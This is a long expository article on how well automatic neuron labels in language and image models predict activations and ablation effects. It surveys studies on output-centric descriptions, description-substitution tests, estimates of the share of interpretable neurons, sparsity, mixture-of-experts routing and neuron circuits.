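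The neuron's automatic description doesn't mention John. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) published it in a database covering every neuron in this model. The paper's descriptions matched a human expert's on automated measures. They summarise when a neuron activates, and a passage about password tools may contain nothing that suggests the name until the model writes it.

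Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to find out which words a vector promotes. Elie describes the measurement behind it in *J-space, open models*. The experimenter nudges the running state at one layer, records how the final layer's state changes, and averages that change over many texts and positions. Multiplying the average by the matrix that turns the final state into word scores shows which words the nudge makes more likely.

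The John neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative, so it adds a negative multiple of w. As an invented example, suppose each unit of activation along w lowers the score of "John" by 0.4. An activation of −3 then raises the score by 1.2, which makes "John" about 3.3 times as likely relative to a word whose score doesn't change.

An experimenter ablating this neuron needs its input label to choose which passages to test and its output label to choose which word to score. Suppose "John" is the next word at one position in 50 in the passages that activate the neuron. Removing the neuron would lower the log-probability of "John" by at most 1.2, so the average damage over all 50 positions would be at most 0.024, which is easy to miss. The other 49 predictions might improve slightly, because the neuron would no longer push the model towards "John".

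### Swapping activations between prompts

Huang and colleagues tested one set of labels on both sides. On the input side, the best-rated GPT-4 labels for GPT-2 XL did poorly. On average, a neuron was active on only 64% of the inputs that fitted its label, and only 50% of the inputs that activated it fitted the label. On the output side, the researchers used an interchange intervention, which gives a neuron the activation it has on a different prompt. For a neuron labelled "years", it would work like this:

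1. Give the model the prompt "The year after 2000 is" and save the neuron's activation.
2. Give it "The year after 2023 is", with the saved activation in place of the neuron's own.
3. Check the next word. If the neuron carries the year in this task, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

The score is the share of prompt pairs on which the answer changes as predicted. The test is demanding because a swap that only disrupts the model will rarely produce exactly 2001.

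The actual tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense and naming a country's capital. Labels about the concepts in these tasks covered about 80,000 neurons, or 27% of the total. The researchers swapped groups of neurons, from 1% of those under study up to all of them, and chose the groups in three ways:

| How they chose the neurons | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|
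| By activation: high on the concept in the test prompts, low on other words | By far the largest |
| By the rating of a GPT-4 label about the concept | About the same as random, except for numbers |
| At random | The baseline |

For numbers, the labelled neurons did better than random ones but still far worse than those chosen by activation.

A good part of this failure must come from labels that describe the inputs poorly, because choosing neurons by activation is also an input-side method and it worked much better. The labels' ratings came from simulation scoring on a handful of excerpts, which seldom reveals that a label is too broad. The result therefore doesn't prove that input-side labels can't predict effects on the output.

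The activation method did have an advantage, because it chose neurons by their activations on the test prompts. Swapping a neuron's activation between the two prompts changes nothing if the activation is the same on both, so a mislabelled neuron that is inactive on both will always fail. Choosing neurons by activation avoids most of these failures.

A correctly labelled neuron can fail the test for the same reason. Suppose a neuron is equally active on every year. "Years" is then a perfect label for its inputs, but swapping its activation between 2000 and 2023 does nothing, because its activation doesn't depend on which year it is. To pass the test, a neuron labelled "years" must respond differently to different years, which is more than most people would mean by the label.

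Vague wording in the labels makes this hard to settle. More than 30% of the descriptions in the GPT-4 set contain the phrase "related to". A label such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not cover question marks. Huang and colleagues point out that two neurons with the same vague label can do different things. A "numerical values" neuron in the first layer might detect a number, while one in a middle layer might help compare two.

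Even good labels might not have led to a neuron that changes the answer by itself, since the researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron did so. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept (about 1,280 neurons in GPT-2 XL) accounted for 80% of the effect. Neurons in middle and later layers had an effect only when swapped across several consecutive layers.

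The input-side results also suggest that information about a concept is spread across many neurons. A labelled neuron alone predicted its concept with an F1 score of 0.56. A trained combination of 16 randomly chosen neurons from a layer scored 0.69, and a combination of 16 neurons with similar labels scored 0.73. Changing one neuron would probably have little effect on the output, whatever its label, because so much of the information is available in other neurons.

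### Writing the label from the output side

One way to try to make a label predict a neuron's effect on the output is to base the label on that effect. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) did this in two ways, for both neurons and directions, in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*.

The cheaper way, vocabulary projection, needs no input text. It multiplies the unit's fixed vector by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next words:

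word scores = U × normalised w

U has one row for each word or word piece in the vocabulary. A language model reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring words and writes a label for them.

The other way is to force the activation high on 32 random snippets of text and record the average change in each word's score. The labelling model receives the 20 words whose scores rose most and the 20 whose scores fell most. This takes more computation, but it includes what later layers do with the unit's vector.

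Labelling a unit well can require knowing both what activates it and how it affects the model's output. One unit in the study was active on text about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it made the model write about war. Neither "business competition" nor "war" would be a good label alone, but together they suggest that the unit contributes the idea of war in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

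To score a label on the input side, the researchers had a language model write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. This test is lenient because any difference in the right direction counts, so a label that is much too broad or too narrow could still pass.

The output test has more steps:

1. Give the model open-ended openings such as "I think" and let it continue for up to 25 tokens while holding the unit's activation at a high value.
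2. Repeat this at several strengths, set so that different units change the model's predictions by about the same amount.
3. Produce two more sets of texts by amplifying two randomly chosen units instead.
4. Show a second language model the label and the three sets, and ask which set matches the label.

The results below are for 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that contains the John neuron. All margins of error are below two points.

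| Basis of the label | Passed input test | Passed output test |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest inputs | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Strongest inputs, best of several labels | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| Change in word scores | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| First, third and fourth labels joined together | 84.9% | 44.6% |

Guessing would give a pass rate of 33.3% on the output test and probably about 50% on the input test. Labels based on a neuron's strongest inputs passed the output test 36.9% of the time. If the judge guesses whenever it can't tell, it recognised the effects of only about 5% of neurons from these labels, compared with about 19% from the output-based labels produced by vocabulary projection. Labels based on outputs therefore predict outputs better, but they still fail for most neurons.

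The second row shows the method used for Choi and colleagues' database. It produced the best input labels in the comparison, but their output score was only a few points above chance, so the missing "John" is probably a typical case.

Some of these failures may come from the test itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy, and scores were higher for directions in the model's running state than for units inside the layers of neurons. They suggest that those layers change the running state gradually, which would make it hard to steer the model with any one unit. The judge can also fail to recognise a correct label from 25 tokens of unnatural text.

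The output-based methods also have limits. They can describe only what words can express, so they may do badly on a unit that tracks position in a sentence. The researchers also didn't distinguish words a unit promotes from words it suppresses. Forcing a neuron's activation high doesn't show whether the model relies on that neuron in ordinary text.

The researchers compared input and output labels by hand for 100 directions in Google's Gemma-2 2B. The two labels were similar in 41 cases. In 23 they described different aspects that fitted together, as with business and war, and in another 23 the output label was a broader version of the input label. In the remaining 13, the labels had no clear relation. All 100 directions had labels that passed both tests, so agreement among units in general is probably lower.

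Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Gonçalo Paulo and others, which found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and an intervention-based score. Using labels' input scores to choose which units to steer with may therefore be worse than choosing at random. It is safest to write both labels and keep them separate. Joining them lowered the input test score of the neurons in the table by less than a point and raised their output test score by nearly eight.

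### Replacing a neuron with its description

In November 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published a test that connects a label to ablation more directly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. The test then asks how well the description can stand in for the neuron:

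1. Ablate the neuron and measure how much the model's loss rises.
2. Have a language model read the description and some text, and predict the neuron's activation at each token.
3. Put the predicted activations into the network in place of the real ones.
4. Measure how much of the rise in loss disappears.

The score is:

recovery = damage undone by the predicted activations / damage that it is possible to undo

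The recovery was 73% of the most that could be restored, which may be less than the total damage. For example, if removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and only 0.008 of that can be restored, a 73% recovery would undo 0.0058 of the increase and leave about 42% of it.

This method improves on simulation scoring by penalizing a wrong prediction more when the network's output depends on that activation. Simulation scoring also predicts activations from a description, but it weights errors the same regardless of the activation's effect on the output. With this method, a description that is right about the important activations and wrong about the unimportant ones should still score well, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain what the model does.

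The result applies to high-activation regimes, which Tigges and colleagues define as activations above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd, together 6% of its activations. They argue that these activations account for most of the neuron's influence on the rest of the network, so they are a sensible place to start.

It also makes the test easier in one respect. Suppose the damage grows with the square of the error in the activation, and a neuron's strong positive activations average 3 with a standard deviation of 1. Setting the neuron to zero at those tokens gives an average squared error of 10, while setting it to a constant 3 gives an error of 1, so the constant would undo 90% of the damage without predicting any differences in strength. Most of the score comes from identifying where the neuron fires strongly, so the score is informative only to the extent that the description has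 to distinguish those tokens from others. Swapping in a description of a different neuron would be a useful control.

The test doesn't check whether a description is right about the neuron's output, because the predicted activation replaces only a, and the network still supplies w. If someone labelled the John neuron "password tools and Gospel authorship" and predicted its activations perfectly, the neuron would still add "John" and the recovery would be 100%. Goodfire's researchers also traced how later neurons use each neuron's output, and their descriptions may well be right about it, but a 73% recovery is evidence only about when the neurons fire and how much those firings matter.

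### Telling firing passages from random text

Tigges and colleagues also report that a judge model, given only a neuron's description, could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This was an easy test because the comparison passages were random text.

Suppose a neuron labelled "US states" fires only on "Colorado". Every passage that makes it fire mentions a state, so the judge correctly predicts firing on all of them. If 4% of random passages mention a state, the judge wrongly predicts firing on about 4% of random passages and is right about the rest. With equal numbers of firing and random passages, its accuracy is 98%. But if one in 40 passages that mention a state mentions Colorado, the neuron fires on only 2.5% of the passages that fit its label.

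Passages about Texas and Utah would expose the mistake. The judge would predict that the neuron fires on all of them, and its accuracy at separating them from Colorado passages would fall to 50%. The 95% figure is therefore good evidence that the descriptions have the right subject, but weak evidence that they have the right scope.

A third test had agents use the descriptions to write new text. Some of this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive because finding a neuron's strongest trigger requires more than a rough idea of its topic. But like other tests on generated inputs, this test is unlikely to reveal that a label is too narrow.

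### One output from unrelated inputs

In Anthropic's study, which appeared two weeks after Goodfire's, Shone and Dunlap instead looked at what neurons contribute to the output when they fire. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

This is compatible with the long record of neurons that respond to unrelated inputs. The John neuron, for example, responds to unrelated inputs but passes this test because it contributes the same word each time. This consistency is partly structural, because a neuron has only one vector to add, whichever input activates it. The network could still have learned vectors that each promote a mix of unrelated concepts, but such vectors are rare.

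A neuron that never promotes two concepts at once could still promote one when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. One label wouldn't be enough for such a neuron, although two might be. The 1% figure is also a share of sampled cases, and converting it into a share of neurons would require knowing how the cases were spread among them.

Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs between layers to test whether the same vector might have a different meaning at layer 10 than at layer 25. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes output labels more trustworthy in general, though it is slightly at odds with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that vocabulary projection works worse in early layers. The J-lens may account for the difference, since it includes the average effect of the layers in between, which plain projection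 skips.

The most important result for ablation is that it usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So if an experimenter removes the John neuron and the model still names John as the author of the fourth Gospel, the output label "John" may still be correct, because other neurons probably supply enough of the answer. Measuring the drop in the probability of "John" would be a much fairer test than checking whether the model gives a different name.

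The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), offers some evidence that labels can guide interventions. The researchers, or a Claude agent working for them, chose neurons using the passages that activated each one most strongly, its automatic description and its J-lens readout. Adding these neurons' vectors to a model's running state steered its behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did.

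This is a far better result than Huang and colleagues got from GPT-4's labels, but the two experiments are very different. The newer one chose neurons using information about outputs, so it can't show how well input labels alone would have done. It also added the vectors at strengths the experimenter controls, whereas an interchange intervention uses only activations the neuron has on real prompts.

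### Weak activations and indirect effects

Goodfire's simulation result leaves out the 94% of activations between the 3rd and 97th percentiles. Tigges and colleagues defend the focus on strong activations by showing that the model's loss rises only 2.9% when they remove the weakest 92.2%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that this percentage excludes a shared block of neurons that processes every token and was left intact, so the model kept more of its activations than the percentage suggests.

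That average is also hard to use for judging a single label, because a 2.9% rise over all text could mean slight damage everywhere or severe damage on a few subjects. If a neuron fires strongly on football and weakly on cooking, a label that describes only the strong activations could pass every test here, even if removing the weak ones made the model's recipes worse. Checking this would require removing only the weak activations and measuring the damage on recipes.

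Effects that pass through later layers are harder to label. Vocabulary projection treats a neuron's vector as if it went straight to the output, so the resulting words may be meaningless for a neuron that mainly switches other neurons on or off. Neuron 1150, the structure-tracking neuron in the grammar experiments, was important because it made other neurons retain whether the subject was singular or plural, which no list of promoted words would show.

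The J-lens partly fixes this because it measures the effect at the final layer, after the later layers have responded. But it averages that response over many texts. If a neuron raises the score of "not" in half of its contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, depending on other neurons' activity, the average is zero. Forcing the neuron high on random snippets has the same drawback, and those snippets may seldom include the contexts where the neuron normally matters.

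The alternative is to trace the effect from neuron to neuron on particular prompts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does this with attribution. A label produced this way would describe a step in a computation, such as "keeps the subject's number available until the verb". An experimenter could test that label by removing the neuron and checking whether the neurons that store the subject's number lose it, before checking which verb form the model produces.

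## What share of neurons pass these tests?

Published estimates of the share of neurons with a clear meaning range from under 2% to nearly 100%. The studies used different networks and different tests. Researchers have counted neurons whose labels people accept, neurons whose activations a description can predict, and neurons with one main role. Others have measured how few neurons a network needs, which is easy to mistake for the share of neurons with correct labels.

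### Early counts

In 2017, Bau and colleagues asked people to check neuron labels in an AlexNet trained on scenes. Raters saw 15 image patches that strongly activated a neuron and said whether a phrase described most of them. The phrases came either from people who had labelled the neurons for an earlier study or from the automatic overlap method. The percentages are shares of all the neurons in a layer.

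| Layer | Neurons | Human label accepted | Overlap label accepted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 59% | 22% |
| conv2 | 256 | 49% | 28% |
| conv3 | 384 | 64% | 35% |
| conv4 | 384 | 67% | 40% |
| conv5 | 256 | 76% | 54% |

In the last layer, people agreed on a theme for 194 of the 256 neurons but accepted the automatic label for only about 138 of them. The gap is largest in the first layer, where the annotated photographs had too few colours and textures to match what the neurons responded to. Since raters saw only the image patches that activated each neuron most strongly, these figures measure precision, not recall.

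It's harder to say how many neurons pass the overlap threshold of 0.04, because the researchers counted concepts instead of neurons. In the 2020 scene network, Bau and colleagues found matches for 93 different concepts among the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer. Several concepts, including "airplane", matched more than one neuron, so the count shows only that at least 18% of the neurons passed. Neurons that were important to many scene classes tended to match concepts better than neurons important to one class or none, so a share weighted by importance would probably be higher than an unweighted one.

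The first counts for language models were far lower. Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 XL, writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the study found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, or roughly 5,200 of 307,200. Cammarata also recalls that in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, from the same year, the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

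Pass rates differ between image and language models partly because the tests differ. OpenAI's descriptions had to predict how active a neuron would be at each token, while the phrases for AlexNet only had to fit most of 15 image patches.

### Ninety percent with one main job

Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued in an October 2026 essay that the field had been far too pessimistic. The essay counts each neuron as having two "neuron poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood.

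The share of neurons that pass is a little lower than the share of poles that pass. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, then 10% to 20% of neurons have at least one such pole, depending on how often both poles of a neuron lack one. So 80% to 90% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, though many would still need two labels, one for each sign.

Having "one main job" is also a looser standard than having an accurate label. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" and expanded to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and counts the additions as related. Suppose 100 passages activate such a neuron, and 75 contain "iy" while 25 contain only "do it yourself". The neuron has one main job in Cammarata's sense, but the label "text containing 'iy'" has a precision of 75%.

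The share depends on how strong an activation must be to count, as Cammarata explains in a note. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so counting weak activations increases the number of concepts attributed to it. In some small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted. Cammarata advises treating any such score as a rough guide.

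Imperfect tools can also make a neuron look worse than it is. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated uses turned out to be places where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. Cammarata reports that a closer look at apparent exceptions almost always finds an explanation like this. That's plausible, but a closer look at the neurons that passed might find unrelated uses too, so rechecking only the failures can only raise the share of neurons that pass.

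The essay's evidence from image networks is more striking. Cammarata and colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with its size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. Under superposition, we would expect the smaller networks to pack unrelated concepts together instead.

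In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect something similar in language models. On this view, a transformer compresses many concepts into the running state that its layers share, where space is short, but not into the neurons. Compression in both places would create too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also notes that one method of splitting a model's weights into working parts finds fewer active parts than there are neurons. This suggests that the neurons aren't overcrowded, although each part could still be spread over several of them.

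### Keeping only the strongest activations

Goodfire's follow-up paper studied a different model, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons, called experts. Another block, the shared expert, processes every token.

The experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total in each layer. For every token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 neurons (7.8%) with the strongest activations. Removing the rest raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

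This result is about sparsity, meaning how few neurons matter at a time, and it involves no labels. A neuron that is strongly active on "Titanic", French verbs and semicolons could pass as easily as one that is strongly active only on "Titanic". Sparsity does make labelling more practical, because a description can be limited to a small part of the neuron's behaviour.

To count a neuron's roles, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for the vast majority of their causal effect. A Colorado neuron, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

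Counting a neuron's modes comes closer to testing its label, but modes describe computations rather than topics. The neuron that adds "John" for both a password tool and a Gospel could have a single mode, even though no short description of its inputs covers both. Weighting modes by their effect also means that rare or weak uses barely count. If a neuron fires on tornadoes half as often as on Colorado, but the tornado firings hardly change the output, the label "Colorado" describes the dominant mode but has a precision of only 67%. Tigges and colleagues themselves say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

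Goodfire reached 95% accuracy at predicting when neurons fire, and Shone and Dunlap found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in roughly 1% of cases. Neither figure measures the share of neurons with correct labels.

### More neurons per token in larger models

inneratom-ai tested whether the sparsity result holds in other models. It used 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense (without separate experts) and six with a mixture of experts. The study capped the rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and found the smallest share of neurons that each model had to keep on each token.

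In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons in the whole model grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.3 million, so the number needed per token still rose:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
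| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The number of mislabelled neurons matters more than their share to anyone who hopes to understand a model through its neurons. Even if 90% of the 286,000 neurons had correct labels, about 29,000 would have wrong ones.

However, the comparison is somewhat stricter for large models, because the budget is a percentage of the loss and larger models usually have a lower loss. If a small model has a loss of 3.0 and a large one a loss of 2.0, a 2.9% budget lets the loss rise by 0.087 in the small model and 0.058 in the large one. A fixed absolute budget might give a smaller increase.

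The study also corrects Goodfire's figure for the share of active neurons the model was keeping, from 7.8% to about 18%, by counting the shared expert's neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12% for the same loss. The model is therefore less sparse than the headline figure suggests, but it can still do without 88% of its active neurons on a typical token with a modest drop in performance.

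### What the router contributes

Expert neurons can also look selective because of the tokens they receive. Suppose numerals make up 5% of ordinary text but 60% of the tokens that the router sends to one expert. If a neuron in that expert responded at random, about 12 of the 20 tokens that activated it most would be numerals. In a dense model, where every neuron receives all the tokens, about one would be.

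The inneratom-ai study found evidence that much of the apparent selectivity of neurons in two mixture-of-experts models comes from having similar tokens grouped together. The neurons' strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only when the researchers measured them on the tokens that the router had sent to their expert. When the researchers sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective.

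Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared expert neurons with neurons in dense models by training classifiers that could use only a few neurons to detect a concept. Expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic, and the gap grew as the router sent each token to a smaller part of the model. They suggest that sparse routing pushes neurons towards a single meaning. The way the router sorts tokens might also explain some of the gap without any change in the neurons. Cammarata used a different test and found dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly similar.

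An expert neuron's label describes the router and the neuron together. The label can still be right in normal use, because the neuron never processes the tokens that the router sends elsewhere. A researcher should compare the label's precision with the concept's base rate among the tokens that reach the expert, because the base rate in ordinary text would be too easy to beat.

It's not yet known how far this applies to Goodfire's results. The inneratom-ai study hasn't yet checked Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. The router can't explain Cammarata's 90% figure, because Qwen3-32B is a dense model and has no router.

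### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

For a narrow task, the number of neurons that matter can be tiny. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". They ranked neurons by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked ones as a "circuit", and set all the others to their mean activations. On 40 new pairs for each type of sentence, they computed:

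faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with everything ablated) / (preference in the intact model − preference with everything ablated)

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's normal preference. The researchers also ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model working, which should bring the same ratio close to 0 if the circuit isn't missing anything important. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures. That is at most about 0.04% of the model's neurons, because the researchers counted a neuron separately at each position in the sentence.

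Differences in method explain part of the contrast with the 286,000 neurons per token in Gemma 3. Arora and colleagues needed to preserve only the preference between two verb forms, while the Gemma 3 study had to preserve the model's predictions in general. Mean ablation also keeps information that the test sentences share, such as that a verb comes next, whereas setting neurons to zero removes it.

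The neuron circuits were about as small as circuits built from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Earlier comparisons favoured these features partly because the comparisons used the layer's output, which sums the contributions of all its neurons, rather than the neurons' own activations. Circuits built from the outputs were about 100 times as large as those built from the activations.

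Here too, the researchers selected neurons by their effect, so a circuit's small size is not evidence that its neurons are labelled correctly. They did use labels in a second experiment, in which the model answered that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of the 257 neurons with high attribution for that answer, they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". They then strengthened, weakened or reversed each group's activations. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's name. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

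One neuron was described as responding to the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. Changing its activation alone switched most answers from the capital to the state across 50 questions of this kind. These results show that some labelled neurons do what their labels suggest. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, so the experiment provides little evidence about the other 234. Even some of the chosen labels fit loosely. For example, one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston.

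### Compared with random directions

A high share of interpretable neurons means little unless we know how many random combinations of neurons would pass the same test. A person or language model shown 20 passages will often find a theme in them, even if the passages were chosen because they activate a random combination of neurons. Earlier research on image networks concluded that single neurons were no more meaningful than random combinations of them.

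In 2017, Bau and colleagues tested whether every direction in a layer is equally meaningful by replacing the layer's neurons with random mixtures of them. The number of distinct concepts fell by 80%, and less mixing caused smaller falls. The number would have stayed about the same if every direction were equally meaningful, so individual neurons in that network were more meaningful than random mixtures. The 80% is not the fall in the share of units that pass, because many units can match the same concept.

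Measures of sparsity also need a baseline. Randomly rotating any set of 4,096 activations produces values that follow a bell curve, and the largest 7.8% of them hold about 38% of the total squared activation. Keeping a few of the strongest values therefore preserves a fair amount in any set of directions, so a test of sparsity in neurons should measure how much more it preserves for them.

The same reasoning applies to Cammarata's estimate. If judges found one main job for 90% of neuron poles but only 20% of random directions, that would be strong evidence that neurons are a natural unit. If the figure for random directions were 80%, most of the 90% would reflect the judges' leniency. The judges shouldn't know whether they are looking at a neuron pole or a random direction. Tigges and colleagues compare their own analysis of modes with random-direction baselines, and inneratom-ai has announced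 a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

### Compared with learned directions

Neurons can outperform random directions without being the best unit to study. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, and each later one is the direction at right angles to all earlier ones along which they vary most. The most important components accounted for more of the network's behaviour than the most important neurons, and participants in a user study found the components easier to interpret.

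Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran a larger comparison with 481 online participants, 392 of whom completed it successfully. They sampled 80 neurons from each of two image networks. For each neuron, they learned ten directions from the activations on the 300 images that activated it most, and chose the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that barely did. They chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

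| Network | Contrasting images | Correct for neurons | Correct for learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Any subject | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Matched subject | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Matched subject | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second and third experiments matched the subjects of the images because participants could otherwise succeed without seeing the pattern. For example, if the nine contrasting images all showed monkeys, participants could simply choose the picture without a monkey. The researchers think matching only partly solved this problem.

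These percentages are shares of trials, not of neurons. If participants guessed whenever they didn't see the pattern, they saw it in about 52% of the second experiment's trials with neurons and 70% of those with directions. The directions had some advantage, because the researchers fitted them to a subset of the images that activated each neuron most strongly, which favours a narrower pattern. The researchers also didn't include a condition with random directions. Still, the directions mattered at least as much as the neurons to the networks' decisions, so the directions weren't clearer to participants just because they were trivial.

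ResNet50 looked more interpretable than VGG16 when participants judged learned directions, but the two networks did not differ significantly when participants judged neurons. Ranking models by their share of clear neurons may therefore partly measure how closely each model's concepts align with single neurons.

Both comparisons used older image networks, so they don't refute recent claims about language models. But they show that people can find neurons fairly understandable and still find other directions easier to understand.

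### Which inputs the share covers

Every share also depends on the probing dataset. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that Goodfire's conclusions should be tested on difficult kinds of text: new patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, rare tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A neuron might function differently on these texts than on ordinary web pages.

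Such inputs matter because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour that developers haven't seen. testingthewaters therefore proposes comparing a neuron-based explanation with what someone could predict just by reading the prompt. An auditor may learn nothing new from a correctly labelled "Colorado" neuron that is active on a prompt about Denver. The label would be more useful if the neuron were active when nothing in the prompt suggested Colorado.
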